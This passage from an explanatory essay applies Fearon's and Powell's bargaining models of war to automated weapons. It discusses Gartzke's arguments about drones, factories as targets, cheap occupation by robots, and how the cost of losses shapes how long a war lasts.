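Peace may also be harder to reach. Gartzke argues that losing machines reveals less about a government's resolve than losing people, so battles do less to align the two sides' expectations. A ceasefire also gives both sides time to rebuild their stockpiles. By Powell's condition for preventive war, a state should refuse a truce if its rival would gain too much strength from the pause. This can prolong a war even when both sides know exactly how strong they are.

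To stop a rival from rebuilding, a state has to destroy or capture its factories. Gartzke expects industry to replace land and population as the main basis of military power, which would make factories the most valuable targets. In a war over the province, the defender might then have to attack deep inside the challenger's territory. That would raise both sides' costs and bring the war closer to cities.

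Fearon's model assumes that the winner holds the province at no cost, but occupation has usually needed large numbers of soldiers. Gartzke thinks this need helped to end European colonialism and reduce interest in conquest. Cheap ground robots could patrol occupied land and make conquest attractive again. If robots cut the cost of holding the province from 0.20 to 0.05 of its value, a challenger with an even chance of winning would expect to gain 0.075 more from war, even if the robots didn't help it in battle.

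Expensive machines may not lead to wars of production. Britain and Germany kept their fleets mostly in port during the First World War because the ships were too valuable to risk. Gartzke suggests that some automated forces might become just as valuable, which could deter war or return the fighting to human soldiers. The defender's long-range aircraft are more likely to be held back than the challenger's cheap drones.

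Supporters of the models can answer that long wars decided by production are older than drones, and that the lottery's two numbers can stand for the average result and average cost of a war of any length. A government deciding whether to start a war may need only these averages, provided that both sides expect roughly the same ones. But it cannot work out from them how long the war will last. In the table, when monthly losses fall from 3,000 to 2,200, the defender wins after about eight months instead of losing after four.
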